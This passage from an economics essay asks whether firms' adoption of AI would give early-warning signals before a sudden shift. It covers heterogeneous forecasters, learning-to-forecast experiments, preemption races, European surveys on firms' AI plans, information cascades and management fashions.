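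But variety among firms can also remove the fold. If their costs follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, f is at most 0.4/s. In Banerjee and Wang's central case, G′ is about 3.4 per cent of payroll, so fG′ can reach one only if s is below 1.4 per cent of payroll. If costs vary more than that, there is one equilibrium at every level of AI capability, and firms automate without a sudden break. The statistics could still rise, and an analyst could easily mistake the rise for a sign of an approaching fold. At s = 1.6 per cent, for example, fG′ climbs to 0.86 midway through the change.

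Short records are another problem because they make fluctuations look less persistent than they are. Twenty yearly observations of a series whose true autocorrelation is 0.95 would typically give an estimate closer to 0.75.

### A mixture of forecasters

Firms can also differ in how they forecast. In the earlier equation for an industry's delegated share, either all the firms extrapolated or all of them looked ahead. Now let a proportion m look ahead, knowing that the rest will simply repeat last month's figure. The fraction φ of a deviation that survives each month then solves

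amφ² − φ + a(1 − m) = 0,

where a has the same meaning as before. With the same outside shocks, the delegated share has these autocorrelations:

| Proportion of firms that look ahead | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| a = 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

A minority of forward-looking firms hardly weakens the signal. As a approaches one, so does φ, if at most half of the firms look ahead. If more than half do, φ approaches only (1 − m)/m, so recovery slows somewhat but never stops. When three quarters look ahead, for example, this limit is one third.

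### Traders who change their rule

The mixture of forecasters can change over time. *Heterogeneous beliefs and routes to chaos in a simple asset pricing model* (Brock and Hommes, 1998) describes traders who switch between forecasting rules according to how profitable each has been. In the simplest version, fundamentalists spend C on research and expect the price of a share to return to its fundamental value, which depends on future dividends. Trend followers spend nothing and expect any gap between price and value to grow by a factor g.

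If n is the share of trend followers and r the interest rate, the gap z follows

(1 + r)z(t) = n·g·z(t−1).

When the price is close to the fundamental value, neither rule earns much from trading, so trend followers are ahead by C, the research cost they avoid. Their share of traders is then 1/(1 + exp(−βC)), where β measures how strongly traders respond to differences in profit. With r = 0.05 and g = 1.08, the fraction of a gap between price and fundamental value that remains after each period is 0.51 when βC is 0, 0.91 when it is 2 and 0.98 when it is 3. The fraction reaches one when βC is about 3.6.

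At that point the market goes through a pitchfork bifurcation, in which two stable equilibria replace one. Here, one is a price above the fundamental value and the other a price below it. Hommes (2005), in *Heterogeneous Agent Models*, explains that if β rises further, these prices also become unstable, and the market cycles around them or fluctuates chaotically. Recovery slows before the first bifurcation because these traders judge a rule by its past profits.

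### Forecasting in the laboratory

Economists have tested whether people forecast like this in learning-to-forecast experiments, where a participant's only task is to predict a price. Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2004), in *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*, divided 78 people into thirteen markets of six and paid them for accuracy. A computer turned their forecasts into a price. Hommes (2025), in *Adaptive Heuristics in Macroeconomics*, gives the rule:

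price = 60 + b × (average forecast − 60) + a random shock.

In some markets b was 20/21, so high forecasts raised the price, as they do for shares (a strategic complementarity). In the others b was −20/21, so high forecasts lowered it, as they do for a crop that farmers plant more of when they expect a high price. In most such experiments, participants see past prices and know the direction of the effect but not its size. If they all understood the rule and trusted each other to understand it, they would forecast 60 in both kinds of market from the start.

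Bao and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2012 with eight groups of each kind, and twice moved the equilibrium price without telling anyone, from 56 to 41 and later to 62. The price soon settled at each new level in the groups where high forecasts lowered it, but in the groups where high forecasts raised it, the price moved slowly towards the new level and then overshot by a wide margin.

People in the second kind of market reasonably followed trends, because almost any shared forecast there nearly comes true. If everybody expects a price of 80, for example, the price will be about 79. In simulations that Hommes describes, artificial forecasters that searched for the best simple rule in these markets ended up predicting roughly the last price plus 0.9 times its latest change. The argument's first premise therefore works against its second, because when people's choices reinforce each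 other, recent figures are a good guide to what others will do and people have less reason to look further ahead.

The experiments are less encouraging about when a warning would come. *Adaptive Behavior in the Lab* (Hennequin, Hommes and colleagues, 2025) found that laboratory markets became unstable under conditions that should be stable according to most theories of learning. Hommes gives an example in which participants forecast inflation and output while a simulated central bank set interest rates. In theory, raising the rate by 1.005 points for each extra point of inflation was enough to keep inflation stable, but in most groups inflation exploded. It stabilized when the bank raised the rate by 1.5 points instead. An analyst who waited for recovery to slow as much as theory requires could therefore act too late.

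Beliefs can also cause a false alarm. In another of Hommes's examples, people forecast inflation from its past average and autocorrelation. Inflation's autocorrelation in the same economy can settle at 0.31 or 0.996, depending on people's initial beliefs. A move from the lower value to the higher would look like severe slowing down even if the fundamentals had not changed.

These results may not fully apply to companies. The experimenters asked for forecasts only one or two periods ahead and gave participants little information about the market, which encouraged them to rely on recent prices. A company considering a large AI contract can hire analysts and ask its rivals' suppliers what they are building.

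### House prices in eight countries

Housing data offer a test outside the laboratory. Bolt, Demertzis and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying booms and busts in house prices under heterogeneous expectations*, fitted a Brock–Hommes type of model to house prices in eight countries from 1970 to 2017. In the model, some buyers expect the gap between prices and a fundamental value based on rents to shrink, others expect it to grow, and buyers switch to whichever view has done better recently.

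*Complex Methods in Economics* (Bolt, Demertzis and colleagues, 2011), an early draft of this work, estimates that one group of American buyers expected the gap to shrink to 0.89 times its size each quarter, while the other expected it to grow to 1.13 times its size. At these rates, the gap grows whenever fewer than about half of buyers expect it to shrink. Around 2007 hardly any buyers expected it to shrink, according to the estimates, but around 2009 almost all did.

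In the published version, Bolt and colleagues propose the average of buyers' growth factors as an early warning. When it exceeds one, prices are moving away from their fundamental value faster and faster. They concede that this measure identifies a bubble in progress but does not necessarily predict when it will end, and some of the booms and slumps they found lasted ten years or more. The measure also comes from fitting the model to prices, so it isn't independent evidence of what buyers believed.

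In the draft, Bolt and colleagues also tested the standard statistics. Autocorrelation and variability rose before American house prices fell, but no more than they had at other times, and the Dutch results were unclear. Yet in the model both markets were almost exactly at the boundary of stability, where recovery should be very slow. Bolt and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear warning to random shocks. In their simulations, shocks a tenth of the estimated size were enough to move prices to another equilibrium before the statistics reached alarming levels.

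### When people's responses hide the signal

When people react to present conditions, the warning signal does not always become clearer. In *Early warning signals of regime shifts in coupled human–environment systems*, Bauch and colleagues (2016) used data on old-growth forests in Oregon to compare a forest model that includes people's responses with one that leaves them out. According to the review *Network resilience* (2020), people's responses partly muted the warning signals, and could draw the forest towards a tipping point and keep it near one. The signals were also ambiguous, because they could come before either the forest's collapse or its preservation.

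Planting trees can mute the warning from a declining forest, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the forest's own recovery rate falls from 0.5 to 0.05 a year as it nears a fold, which would raise its yearly autocorrelation from 0.61 to 0.95. If people plant trees whenever the forest shrinks, and this adds 0.3 to the recovery rate, autocorrelation rises only from 0.45 to 0.70. These readings are accurate, because the forest does recover faster with help. But if the planting budget runs out near the fold, the forest is suddenly left with only its own weak recovery. An insurance association that paid for extra training whenever the number of claims handlers dipped could hide the loss of skilled staff in the same way.

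Data on the people may then be more useful. *Modelling coupled human–environment complexity for the future of the biosphere* reports that in many models of this kind, social signals predicted abrupt shifts much better than environmental ones. For the insurers, this would mean tracking the association's spending on training as well as the number of handlers.

### AI agents as forecasters

Firms may eventually let AI agents make some of these decisions, and the agents would have to guess what others will do. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Meet Each Other*, tested fifty agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5. Each agent predicted how many others would join an activity, then decided whether to join. The payoff from joining was a private value between 0 and 49, plus β for every other participant, minus a price. At each price, only one prediction comes true if every agent makes it.

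When the agents knew nothing of earlier rounds, their forecasts were typically off by 6.7 participants at β = 0.25 and 14.0 at β = 0.75. They expected too few participants at low prices and too many at high ones, as they would if they followed the chain of reactions only part of the way. At β = 0.75, raising the price by 1 causes one agent to leave directly and three more to leave because others have left.

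Seeing earlier rounds helped when prices moved steadily in one direction. With the longest record, the error fell to about 2 with weak network effects and 5 with strong ones. When prices swung back and forth towards a middle value, the error stayed at 13.9 with strong effects.

These agents relied on the past much as people do in the laboratory, which would favour slowing down. But the game could not have produced an expectation-driven switch, because β was below one in both versions. Each extra participant that agents expect brings in β more participants, so β corresponds to fG′. With β above one, everyone joining and nobody joining would both have been equilibria at some prices.

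GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models may well get the prediction right, since it takes only school algebra. If many firms used copies of the same model, their forecasts would also be more alike, and the differences that restore the signal would shrink.

### A checklist for judging a sector

These results suggest four questions to ask before trusting an indicator that shows no warning. The answers for the two sectors are rough judgements. The first sector is a company that builds the most advanced AI models and is handing its own research and programming over to them.

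| Question | Slowing down is more likely if | Frontier AI company | School system |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far ahead do people plan? | They react to recent results | Several years, based on forecasts of AI | Often one budget year at a time |
| How long do contracts bind them? | For many years | Briefly, since it can reassign tasks to its own models within days | For years, through staff contracts and curricula |
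| How much do they differ? | Widely | Little, as a few similar companies compete | A lot, in pupils, staff and money |
| How do they learn what others are doing? | Slowly, from past figures | Quickly, from product launches and staff who change jobs | Slowly, from inspections and yearly statistics |

The answers to the first two questions affect how far expectations alone can move a sector. In Banerjee and Wang's central case, the highest share of full teams from which a cascade can start would fall from 99 to about 87 per cent if firms could reorganise only every ten years on average instead of every two. If firms could still reorganise every two years on average but discounted the future at 50 per cent a year instead of 5, the share would fall to 78 per cent.

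All four answers lead to the same conclusion for the AI company. Even if the share of work its staff do recovered from disturbances at its normal speed, that would be little help in predicting what happens next month, since the company could change course as soon as it expected a rival to do so.

A school system is a better candidate for early-warning statistics if schools make their own decisions. If one ministry buys an AI tutor for every school, the differences between schools stop mattering and a single decision may switch the whole system. Long contracts also slow recovery at all times, so analysts would need decades of yearly figures to detect further slowing. Monthly records of which tasks teachers still do themselves would provide more observations, but analysts would still have to follow the schools for many years.

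## Racing to adopt before rivals

The argument that social transitions can happen without a slowing-down warning depends on firms moving early because of what they expect others to do. Competing firms have a reason to move early, since the first company in a market to use a new technology often earns more from it than the second. Economists have modelled such races since the early 1980s, and two recent experiments tested whether news about competitors changes firms' plans for AI.

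### Two firms and a falling price

*On the diffusion of new technology* (Reinganum, 1981) describes how a firm chooses when to adopt a cost-cutting invention. Adopting it gets cheaper with time, but a firm that waits gives up profits, and its rival may adopt first.

Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014) illustrate this with numbers in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*. Suppose two insurers can each buy an AI system for handling claims, which costs 20,000 today and falls in price at a rate of 24 per cent a year. An insurer earns an extra 440 a year while it is the only one with the system, and an extra 300 a year once both have it. Both discount future money at 10 per cent a year.

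Waiting therefore saves an insurer 34 per cent of the price per year. Without a rival, it would buy once this saving fell to the profit it was losing by waiting. That happens after 11.4 years, at a price of 1,294, if the profit is 440, and after 13.0 years, at a price of 882, if the profit is 300.

The second insurer to buy will earn 300, so it buys after 13.0 years. Discounted to today, that is worth 577. Buying first, at time t, is worth

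L(t) = 4,400(e^(−0.1t) − e^(−1.3)) + 3,000e^(−1.3) − 20,000e^(−0.34t).

The first term is the profit while the rival doesn't have the system, the second is the profit after the rival buys it, and the third is the system's price.

| Year of first purchase | 9.5 | 10.1 | 10.7 | 11.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of buying first | 529 | 577 | 602 | 611 |
| Value of buying second | 577 | 577 | 577 | 577 |

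If both insurers had to commit to a date in advance, as in Reinganum's model, one would buy after 11.4 years and the other after 13.0. The first would end up 34 better off. In Fudenberg and Tirole's *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985), firms can watch each other and react. The insurer that was going to be second would then rather buy first, after 11.3 years. Its rival can predict this and would buy after 11.2, and so on. This race, which economists call preemption, stops at 10.1 years, when buying first is worth no more than buying second. The first insurer pays about 1,765 for the system instead of 1,294 and loses its whole advantage.

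Fear of a rival can make a firm act more than a year early. But the system is worth less to an insurer when its rival also has one, which is the opposite of strategic complementarity. The equilibrium outcome is also unique, except for which insurer adopts first. Firms can therefore move early, as the argument's second premise requires, without meeting the first or third premise.

Fudenberg and Tirole found an exception. If going first brings little gain, both firms can also wait and adopt together later. This requires that a firm without the technology loses money when its rival adopts, a loss the numerical example leaves out. Expectations then matter, because either firm would stop waiting if it began to doubt that the other would keep waiting.

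### When several firms move together

With three insurers, the first two may buy the system at the same moment. Suppose each earns an extra 150 a year once all three have it. The purchase dates then depend on how much each earns when only two have it.

| Yearly profit with one, two and three adopters | First purchase | Second purchase | Third purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 440, 240, 150 | 10.5 years | 12.4 years | 15.9 years |
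| 440, 300, 150 | 11.0 years | 11.0 years | 15.9 years |

In the lower row, being second is much better than being third. Once one insurer has bought the system, the other two race for second place, which brings the second purchase forward to 11.0 years. An insurer that wants to be first has to buy before then, but even one that was sure of having the system to itself forever would wait 11.4 years for the price to fall. Paying extra for a monopoly that lasts a few weeks isn't worthwhile, so the first two purchases happen together.

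Larger groups can form in the same way if the profits are close together. In one of Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler's examples, five firms adopt on five different dates when the third adopter brings each firm's profit to 300. If the third adopter brings it to 316 instead, the first three firms adopt on the same date.

Adding competitors does not always make the first adoption earlier. Here, adding a third insurer delays the first purchase from 10.1 to 11.0 years. *Competition, timing of entry and welfare in a preemption game* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2013) shows that in a standard model of competition, having more than two firms does not make the first entry earlier, although every entry after the first happens sooner than is best for society.

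Researchers who studied cash machines in banks and optical scanners in grocery stores found that one firm's adoption sped up adoption by others. They usually attributed this to firms or customers learning from the first adopter. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler point out that a race alone could produce the same pattern.

An analyst who counted adopters in the three-insurer example would record zero for eleven years and then two. Autocorrelation and variance would give no warning, because they describe fluctuations and the series has none before the jump. The price of the system would be a much better guide, because anyone who also knew the profits could calculate the date years ahead, but real companies keep such figures to themselves. *Preemption Games with Private Information* examines races in which firms hide their progress, and offers a strategic reason for the common belief that "big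 things happen fast". Installing a real system takes months, so pilot projects and job advertisements might give some notice. But Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler note that most adoption data are yearly, which is too coarse to show even the clusters clearly.

### Traders who wait for each other

People who expect a sudden change sometimes wait to act on it. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) models professional traders who know a share is overpriced but keep it because they hope to sell just before everyone else does.

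Suppose a share price rises 4 per cent a month faster than the company's prospects justify. Traders notice this one after another over 20 months, and none knows how many others noticed earlier. Less careful investors keep buying, so the price collapses only when half the traders have sold.

Suppose also that every trader waits equally long after noticing. A trader who is about to sell can see that the price has not collapsed yet, so fewer than half of the others noticed before she did. She knows almost nothing else about how early she noticed. To her, the collapse is about equally likely to come at any time in the next ten months, so the risk of it coming in the next month is roughly 10 per cent. Keeping the share for that month earns an extra 4 per cent, which is worth the risk as long as a collapse would cost her less than 40 per cent, because a tenth of 40 is 4.

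The share becomes that overpriced after 12.8 months, and the price then collapses. By then 64 per cent of the traders know that it is overpriced, which is more than enough to have ended the overpricing earlier, but each waits 2.8 months after noticing before selling.

Abreu and Brunnermeier compare this with the behaviour of hedge funds during the internet boom. Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed a large fund for George Soros, knew that technology shares were overvalued but kept them too long. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said. The Tiger fund had refused to buy such shares, and it closed because it couldn't match the returns of funds that bought them.

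The model has a single equilibrium, so the crash doesn't depend on a switch from one equilibrium to another. Only half of the traders can get out in time, and the competition to be among them rules out the other outcomes possible in a currency attack. Even news that contains little information can still set off a crash if it gives everyone the same moment to sell.

The price in the example rises at a constant rate until it collapses, so it gives no warning. The traders' holdings would give one, because the first traders sell ten months before the crash. Insurers might behave similarly if they expected human-run claims departments to become outdated but still profited from them. Their market shares would look normal, but an analyst who could see their confidential contracts with AI suppliers might notice that some insurers were preparing to give up their human-run departments.

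### Telling firms about their rivals

These models assume that firms care about their rivals' plans. Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Innovation without Borders* by adding an experiment to a regular European Central Bank survey at the end of 2025. Senior managers at 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries guessed what share of similar firms had invested in AI by June 2025, first in their own country and then in Germany, France and Italy. The researchers told a randomly chosen half the actual shares, taken from an earlier round of the survey. On average, managers guessed 14 percentage points too low for their own country and 7 points too low for Germany, France and Italy.

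All the firms then forecast how many of their peers would invest in AI over the next twelve months, and said how much of their own investment they expected to put into AI.

| Average answer | Firms without the figures | Firms given the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Share of domestic peers expected to invest in AI | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Share of peers in Germany, France and Italy expected to invest | 28.2% | 31.5% |
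| Share of own investment planned for AI | 8.33% | 10.13% |

The figures raised planned spending on AI by about a fifth. To find out which rivals mattered, Baumann and colleagues used the fact that firms had made different mistakes about domestic and foreign peers, and so had different beliefs to correct. They estimate that for each extra percentage point of domestic peers a firm expects to invest in AI, it plans to put 0.57 percentage points more of its own investment into AI. Expectations about foreign peers had no significant effect.

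The effect depended on how wrong the managers' guesses had been, and firms that had guessed too high for their own country tended to lower their plans. This is hard to explain if the managers mentioned more AI spending only because the survey had just told them about AI.

The result supports the idea that firms act on what they expect of rivals, but it is weaker evidence about how far ahead they look. The researchers changed firms' expectations by telling them what others had already done, and a firm that only extrapolated from that information would have reacted in the same way. Firms also based their forecasts for the coming year largely on what they believed about current investment, much like the forecasters in the laboratory experiments.

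Baumann and colleagues measured intentions and did not follow up on what firms spent, so it is also unclear how much of the planned spending will happen. About three quarters of the firms without the figures planned to put some money into AI within a year, although only about 28 per cent of firms had ever invested in it by June 2025. Many of these plans may not be carried out. If most are serious, firms are badly underestimating one another, since the same group expected fewer than a quarter of their domestic peers to invest. Their expectations could then rise considerably once they noticed.

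An earlier experiment in Italy had a different result. In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) gave half of about 3,000 firms in a Bank of Italy survey accurate figures on how many competitors used AI and robots. The firms had underestimated these numbers by an average of 24.6 points, according to *Competing in the Dark*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the study. The information led more firms to plan to use robots but had no significant effect on plans to use AI. The summary suggests that about half of the firms already intended to use AI by 2027, which left less room for an increase. Robots are also an established technology in Italian factories, while companies often adopt AI as an experiment, so a rival's use of AI is harder to interpret.

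The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Italian study measured whether firms intended to adopt AI. Baumann and colleagues also found no significant effect on a similar measure, whether a firm planned any AI investment at all. The clear effect in their study was on how much firms planned to spend.

### Competition or learning

A firm might follow its rivals into AI because it fears losing customers to them. It might also conclude from their choices that AI works better than it had thought. This second reason would apply even to a monopolist.

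Whether firms are learning from each other or competing matters for the argument about slowing down. If they are only learning, AI is worth the same to each firm however many others use it, so news about other firms affects their decisions only until they know how useful AI is. If they are competing, their expectations of each other still matter after everyone understands the technology.

Baumann and colleagues looked for signs of competition by comparing groups of firms. The effect of domestic peers was 0.84 for firms with low sales and 0.43 for firms with high sales. It was 0.80 in markets with many competitors and 0.42 in markets that a few firms dominate. It was also larger for firms that exported little. These differences are consistent with competition, but the estimates are so imprecise that each difference could be due to chance.

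The lack of response to foreign firms also suggests that firms are reacting to competition rather than learning from others. A Portuguese builder competes mainly with other Portuguese builders but could learn about AI from German ones. However, the builder might reasonably think that what works in Germany is a poor guide to what will work in Portugal, because the language and regulations are different. Baumann and colleagues conclude that they cannot fully separate the two explanations.

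### Complementarity without a second equilibrium

Even if firms respond to competition, the industry may not have two equilibria. Under Cooper and John's condition, it can have two only if firms respond at least one-for-one at some level of adoption.

The 0.57 estimate can't be compared directly with the threshold of one, because it relates the share of rivals that invest in AI to the share of a firm's budget that goes to AI. Baumann and colleagues' results for whether a firm plans any AI investment come closest to using the same measure on both sides. In those results, each extra percentage point in the share of domestic peers expected to invest raises a firm's own probability of investing by 0.54 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.3, so the true response could be zero or strong enough for two equilibria.

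Suppose that, at every level of adoption, each extra 1 per cent of firms investing in AI leads another 0.54 per cent to invest. If good news about AI made an extra 10 per cent of firms invest, others would follow them, then more would follow those, and adoption would end up about 22 percentage points higher. That is more than double the initial effect, but the increase would not sustain itself. If the news turned out to be false and firms could undo their investments, adoption would return to its old level.

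Firms may also respond more strongly at some levels of adoption than the average suggests. They might hardly react while a tenth of their rivals use AI but react strongly when the share approaches half, because suppliers and customers then begin to expect AI use. The experiment measured responses to fairly small changes in beliefs, mostly at low levels of expected adoption. Baumann and colleagues assume a response below one in their theoretical model, so it has only one equilibrium.

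### When automation pays whatever rivals do

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, a firm's decision to automate does not depend on its rivals. Falk and Tsoukalas assume that workers buy what their own sector produces, so replacing workers reduces sales for every firm in that sector.

Suppose a worker costs 100 a year and AI can do the same job for 60, so replacing the worker saves 40. The worker recovers 25 of the lost wage elsewhere and would have spent 80 per cent of the remaining 75 on the sector's products, so the sector's sales fall by 60. If the sector has ten equal firms, each loses only 6 in sales. The table shows how one firm's profit changes, per job, if each firm either keeps all its workers or replaces them all.

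| | The other nine keep their workers | The other nine automate |
|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps its workers | 0 | −54 |
| This firm automates | +34 | −20 |

The firm is 34 better off if it automates, whatever the others do. All ten therefore automate, and each ends up 20 worse off than if none had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each participant's best choice leaves them all worse off.

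A change in expectations can't prevent this outcome. If the head of the largest firm announced that it would keep its workers, and everyone believed it, the others would still gain by automating. In an industry with two equilibria, by contrast, a credible announcement might be enough to keep everyone in the better one. Falk and Tsoukalas make the same distinction and conclude that firms could not solve the problem by talking to each other or through voluntary agreements. A universal basic income would support people who lost their jobs but leave the gain of 34 unchanged. Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated job equal to the sales that other firms lose, which is 54 here. A firm that automated would then lose 20.

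Banerjee and Wang's model has two equilibria because a fall in demand hurts firms that keep their staff more than automated ones. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, lost demand hurts both kinds of firm equally. Whether expectations matter therefore depends partly on whether firms that keep their staff lose more profit than automated ones when sales fall. Company accounts could help answer that question.

If automation is always profitable, society could come to depend heavily on AI without any tipping point. Suppose some jobs are harder to automate than others, so each additional 1 per cent of jobs costs 1 more per job to automate than the last. Each firm then automates 34 per cent of its jobs when AI costs 60 per job, and 54 per cent when AI costs 40. In both cases, the firms would do best collectively if none of them automated any jobs. Automation rises steadily as AI gets cheaper, so early-warning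 statistics have no approaching fold to detect, and observers would need to watch the price of AI instead.

The model has only one period, one sector and identical firms, and the experimental evidence for it is mixed. If automation were profitable regardless of what rivals did, telling firms about their rivals should not change their plans, unless they learned something about AI itself. The Italian result for AI fits this prediction, but the larger European study does not, unless firms planned the extra spending because of what they learned about AI.

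## Copying others: information cascades and management fashion

The European experiment on AI investment could not show whether firms were competing with their rivals or learning from them. A firm that learns from its rivals' choices is copying what they have already done, whereas a forward-looking firm tries to work out what they will do next. Copying doesn't depend on the argument's first premise, but it can also change a whole industry suddenly.

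### Two purchases are enough

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how sensible people can all copy the same mistake. In an insurance version of its model, an AI system for handling claims costs 0.5 and is equally likely to be worth 1 or nothing. Each insurer runs a pilot that gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time. The insurers then decide one after another whether to adopt the system, and each can see earlier insurers' choices but not their pilot results.

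The first insurer buys the system if its pilot succeeded. The second can work out the first pilot's result from that decision. If its own pilot had the same result, it makes the same choice. If the results conflict, they cancel out, and the second insurer tosses a coin.

Suppose the first two both buy. The third insurer then buys even if its own pilot failed, because the first pilot certainly succeeded and the second probably did. Given all three results, it puts the chance that the system works at 57 per cent. The fourth insurer learns nothing from this purchase, since the third would have bought whatever its pilot's result. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third and also buys, as does every insurer after it. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an informational cascade. Two refusals start a cascade of refusals in the same way. If the first two insurers disagree, the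 third is in the same position as the first was.

If pilots are right with probability p, the chance of ending in the correct cascade is

p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)],

which is 0.753 when p is 0.7. About one run in four settles on the wrong choice, usually very early:

| Insurers that have decided | Correct cascade | Wrong cascade | No cascade yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.5% | 19.5% | 21.0% |
| 4 | 72.0% | 23.6% | 4.4% |
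| 10 | 75.3% | 24.7% | under 0.1% |

If 100 insurers published their pilot results, the majority result would be right more than 99.99 per cent of the time, but a cascade leaves nearly all of that information unused.

A respected leader can make matters slightly worse. If the first insurer's pilot is right 71 per cent of the time and every other insurer's is right 70 per cent of the time, the second insurer always copies the first, and so do the rest. The whole industry then relies on one pilot and is wrong 29 per cent of the time.

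### Why cascades break easily

An outsider would put the chance that the system works at 75 per cent after either two purchases or 3,000, because the later buyers ignored the results of their own pilots.

Suppose a regulator tests the system and reports that it doesn't work. The regulator's tests are right only 60 per cent of the time, which makes them less reliable than a single pilot. The report still lowers the estimated chance that the system works from 75 per cent to 67. An insurer whose own pilot failed now puts the chance at 47 per cent and refuses to buy. If the next insurer also refuses, everyone after it will refuse. With these numbers, one weak report turns universal buying into universal refusal 28 per cent of the time. A report from a source that is right less than about 57 per cent of the time would have no effect.

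Strategic complementarity makes a practice more stable as it spreads, because each new user makes it harder to dislodge. Bikhchandani and colleagues argue that a cascade, by contrast, doesn't get stronger as it grows, and that small shocks can often reverse it because copying routinely leaves people close to indifferent.

Even a suspicion that conditions have changed can be enough to change what people do. In one of their examples, individual signals are right 90 per cent of the time, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the better choice changes after the hundredth person. The chance that behaviour changes is more than 9.35 per cent, nearly twice the chance that the better choice does.

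People in this model decide only once, so a broken cascade stops new purchases without undoing old ones. People can suddenly abandon a choice only if they face it repeatedly, as when they renew a software licence or choose what to plant each spring. Bikhchandani and colleagues give a possible example from a village in New Mexico, where 84 growers could choose a new hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old seed. The share who planted it rose from nothing in 1945 to 60 per cent in 1947, then fell to 3 per cent by 1949, after the villagers decided it tasted worse. But anyone who ate the corn could judge its taste, so the growers may have learned from experience without copying each other.

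Frequent public information makes lasting mistakes less likely. If private signals are right 75 per cent of the time and there are no public reports, 81 per cent of cascades are correct. With an average of ten public reports per thousand decisions, 98 per cent are correct by the thousandth decision.

### Fashions in management

Managers may also copy because others will approve. Abrahamson (1996), in *Management Fashion*, argues that boards and investors expect managers to use efficient methods, but it is hard to show that a way of running a company works, so managers adopt methods that boards and investors believe to be efficient. Managers are also expected to keep improving, so the methods have to look new. Consultants, business schools, celebrity experts and the business press compete to supply them. Abrahamson defines a management fashion as a fairly short-lived shared belief, spread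 by these suppliers, that a technique is at the forefront of progress.

Quality circles, in which workers meet to discuss how to improve a product, were one such fashion. Abrahamson cites estimates that about 90 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, adopted them between 1980 and 1982. More than 80 per cent of the adopters had dropped them by 1987. Abrahamson thinks managers turn to fashionable techniques partly to solve real economic and technical problems, not just because they are gullible.

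Approval can restore the complementarity that a pure cascade lacks. If most large insurers have an AI strategy, an insurer without one looks badly run, even if AI hasn't raised the others' profits. The reward for adopting then depends on how many others adopt, as the argument's first premise requires. But a fashion loses its appeal once everybody follows it, so it may not last.

### Bandwagon thresholds

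Rosenkopf and Abrahamson (1999), in *Modeling Reputational and Informational Influences in Threshold Models of Bandwagon Innovation Diffusion*, describe a model they first published in 1993. A firm adopts an innovation when

I + A·n > 0.

I is the profit the firm expects, n is the number of firms that have already adopted, and A measures how hard it is to tell whether the innovation is profitable. A firm that expects a loss will still adopt once enough others have, and the number required is the firm's threshold. The pressure to adopt can be institutional, where a firm fears looking abnormal, or competitive, where it fears falling far behind if the innovation succeeds.

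Suppose A is 0.2 and there are ten firms. The most optimistic expects a profit of 0.1, the next a loss of 0.1, the next a loss of 0.3, and so on down to a loss of 1.7. The first firm adopts on its own judgement. That creates a pressure of 0.2, which outweighs the second firm's expected loss of 0.1. Two adopters create a pressure of 0.4, which outweighs the third firm's expected loss of 0.3. All ten eventually adopt, although nine expected to lose money. If the third firm had expected a loss of 0.5, adoption would have stopped at two firms.

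Rosenkopf and Abrahamson simulated groups of 20 organisations that expected to lose 1 on average. No bandwagons formed when the standard deviation of their expectations was below about 0.4, because hardly any organisation was optimistic enough to start one. Slightly more disagreement produced many followers. Above about 1.0, more disagreement reduced the number of followers again, because the gaps between successive thresholds became too wide. Bandwagons could form even when organisations learned that earlier adopters had lost money.

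*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) reports a simulation in which AI agents play companies. In one example, a cautious financial firm buys an AI product because adoption around it is already very high. The paper interprets this as an informational cascade, but it is an example of competitive pressure, because the agent's main reason is that it will otherwise fall behind competitors. The example is also only evidence of how a language model reasons when it plays a manager.

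### What earlier fashions brought

Staw and Epstein (2000), in *What Bandwagons Bring*, tested whether 100 of the largest American industrial companies benefited from fashionable management techniques. They counted press articles that linked each company to quality programmes, teamwork or employee empowerment. They also used an earlier study based on interviews with managers to identify 36 companies that had seriously introduced total quality management, a company-wide effort to reduce defects.

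Neither measure predicted an improvement in financial performance over three to five years. But companies linked to the techniques gained a better reputation among executives and financial analysts, even after Staw and Epstein adjusted for size, profits and earlier reputation. Those with a real quality programme gained 0.35 points on a rating whose standard deviation across companies was 0.88. Press coverage improved reputations further, whether or not a company had such a programme. Chief executives of companies linked to the techniques also received higher salaries and bonuses, though not more long-term pay, which companies usually tie to results.

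The financial result is less conclusive than it seems. The estimated effect of a quality programme on performance was slightly positive, and the margin of error includes gains of up to about half a standard deviation. Staw and Epstein acknowledge that data on individual factories might have shown benefits not visible in company accounts.

Fashionable technology can bring the same social reward. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology* reports on 109 large companies and eight innovations, including e-commerce and data warehouses. Companies that the press often mentioned alongside an increasingly popular innovation had better reputations the following year.

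### Do firms adopt AI for returns or approval?

If firms adopt AI to gain approval, many should be using it without measurable gains. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these firms, 69 per cent used AI, but 89 per cent of executives reported that it had no effect on productivity over the previous three years.

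That gap has other explanations. A firm can say it uses AI when it uses very little, and the executives used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average. The US Census Bureau, which asks a different question, put adoption among American businesses at 18 per cent in December 2025. The executives also expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, so some were investing ahead of returns, as a forward-looking firm would.

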